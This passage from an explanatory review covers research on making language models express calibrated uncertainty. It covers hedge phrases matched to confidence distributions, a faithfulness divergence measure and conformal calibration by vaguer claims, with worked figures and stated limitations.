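$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{concentration} = \alpha+\beta$$

In the version that worked best, the model answers each question 20 times. If 12 answers say that the bridge opened in 1932, then $\alpha$ is 12 and $\beta$ is 8, which gives a mean of 0.6 and a concentration of 20. Next comes a correction, fitted to other questions whose right answers are known. It changes the mean $\mu$ to

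$$\mu' = \sigma\!\left(w \ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + b\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turned score gaps into probabilities for reward models, and $w$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers. If this lowers the mean to 0.45, the parameters become 9 and 11, because the concentration stays at 20.

The method then looks for hedges with similar curves. To find each hedge's curve, the researchers had a model put it into 20 sentences, using statements such as "The neighbour is home". Three small language models then rated how confident each sentence sounded. For each answer, the method shortlists 30 hedges by their means, keeps the five whose curves are closest in shape, and gives them to a model that rewrites the answer.

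Matching the shapes is somewhat arbitrary, because a hedge's concentration reflects how much the ratings agree, while the concentration for the 20 answers is always 20, regardless of how readers would understand the result.

The researchers' faithfulness measure depends on concentration too. It treats the confidence that readers perceive as a distribution $S$, and updates it to $S^*$ by adding 1 to $\alpha$ if the answer proves right or to $\beta$ if it proves wrong. The "faithfulness divergence" is

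$$\text{FD} = (\alpha+\beta)\cdot \text{KL}(S^* \,\Vert\, S)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If readers perceive 80% confidence on average and the answer is wrong, the divergence is 1.90 with a concentration of 20 and 1.63 with a concentration of 5. A mistake therefore costs more when readers agree that the answer sounded sure. If the answer is right, the figure for a concentration of 20 is only 0.12.

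A lower divergence is better, but the most accurate wording does not always have the lowest average. For statements that are true 90% of the time, again with a concentration of 20, wording that conveys 90% confidence has an average divergence of 0.46, while wording that conveys 75% has 0.29. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a diagnostic tool and not a proper scoring rule, which would give the true probability the best average score. Some of the improvement in faithfulness could come from excessive hedging, so the calibration error is the safer guide.

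With agreement among the 20 answers as the signal, the method reduced the calibration error by 45% to 59% across three collections of questions, averaged over five open models. The divergence fell by 22% to 66%. The rewritten answers did better than answers from a prompt that asked for hedges. They also did better than answers from a variant in which the rewriting model received the curve's parameters but no phrases, so the list of hedges seems to help.

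Using token probabilities as the signal reduced the divergence on the MMLU exam questions by only 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 23 points across models, so some models probably got worse. Agreement between answers was more reliable, but it requires 20 answers to every question, and when all 20 agree, it makes the same correction whether they are right or wrong.

The three models that rated the hedges also scored the rewritten answers, which gives this method an advantage over the others. On other statements, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's ratings, but people would still need to rate the rewritten answers themselves. The method is also limited to certainty markers. The rewriting prompt requires the model to keep the original meaning, so it does not call for correcting quantifiers such as "almost no" or intensifiers such as "incredibly".

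### Replacing a doubtful claim with a vaguer one

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme make a doubtful claim less specific until it is likely enough to be true, instead of keeping the claim and adding a hedge. For example, a model asked for the largest US city might answer Los Angeles, Chicago or New York on different attempts. Instead of hedging a wrong answer with "possibly Los Angeles", it could say "a coastal city", which is less informative but true, since New York is on the coast.

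The researchers had Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times and began with the most common answer. GPT-4o then added the answers closest to it in meaning and wrote a claim to cover each larger set. The researchers put closeness ahead of frequency because a set such as "2019 and 2020" is easier to describe than one with scattered dates. One of them checked 53 of the claims by hand and found that they mostly covered the intended answers.

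Let $\lambda$ be the share of the 100 answers that a claim must cover, and $R(\lambda)$ the long-run share of claims that are wrong at that setting. The method uses questions with known answers to choose a $\lambda$ for which

$$P\big(R(\lambda) \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable error rate and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of exceeding it. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that more than half of the claims are wrong, and keeps the setting only if the data make that hypothesis implausible. The guarantee covers new questions of the same kind as a group. It does not give the chance that any particular claim is true. The error rate also depends on a language model's judgement of whether a vague claim fits the right answer.

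A question about the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman shows how the claims change. The most specific answer, Kyiv, was wrong, and so was the claim that it was a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine. The broader claim that it was a major cultural centre of Ukraine was right. By answering in this way, the small Llama model got a higher share of claims right than GPT-4o did on SimpleQA, which was 38.2%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, which had to give the specific answer.

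Jiang and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness by scoring each claim as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is how probable the claim seems from the question alone. A claim with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9, and one with 1 in 10 scores 2.3. The scores fell steadily as the claims covered more of the answers. The method gave some answer to every question, unlike a model that refuses when unsure, but a user who needs the name of a city may get little from "a coastal city". The researchers left the effect on people's decisions to future work.

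This remedy changes the content of a claim, so it could apply to amounts. A model unsure whether a share is 10% or 20% could write "less than a quarter". But the drug trial's results give the exact figure, 9 of 60, and writing "some participants" instead would make the sentence safer but less useful. Eida and colleagues showed that code can reject a false quantifier when the data are in a table, but code cannot reject one that is true and uninformative. Telling a model to be accurate is not a dependable alternative, because that instruction made most models' summaries broader in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests.
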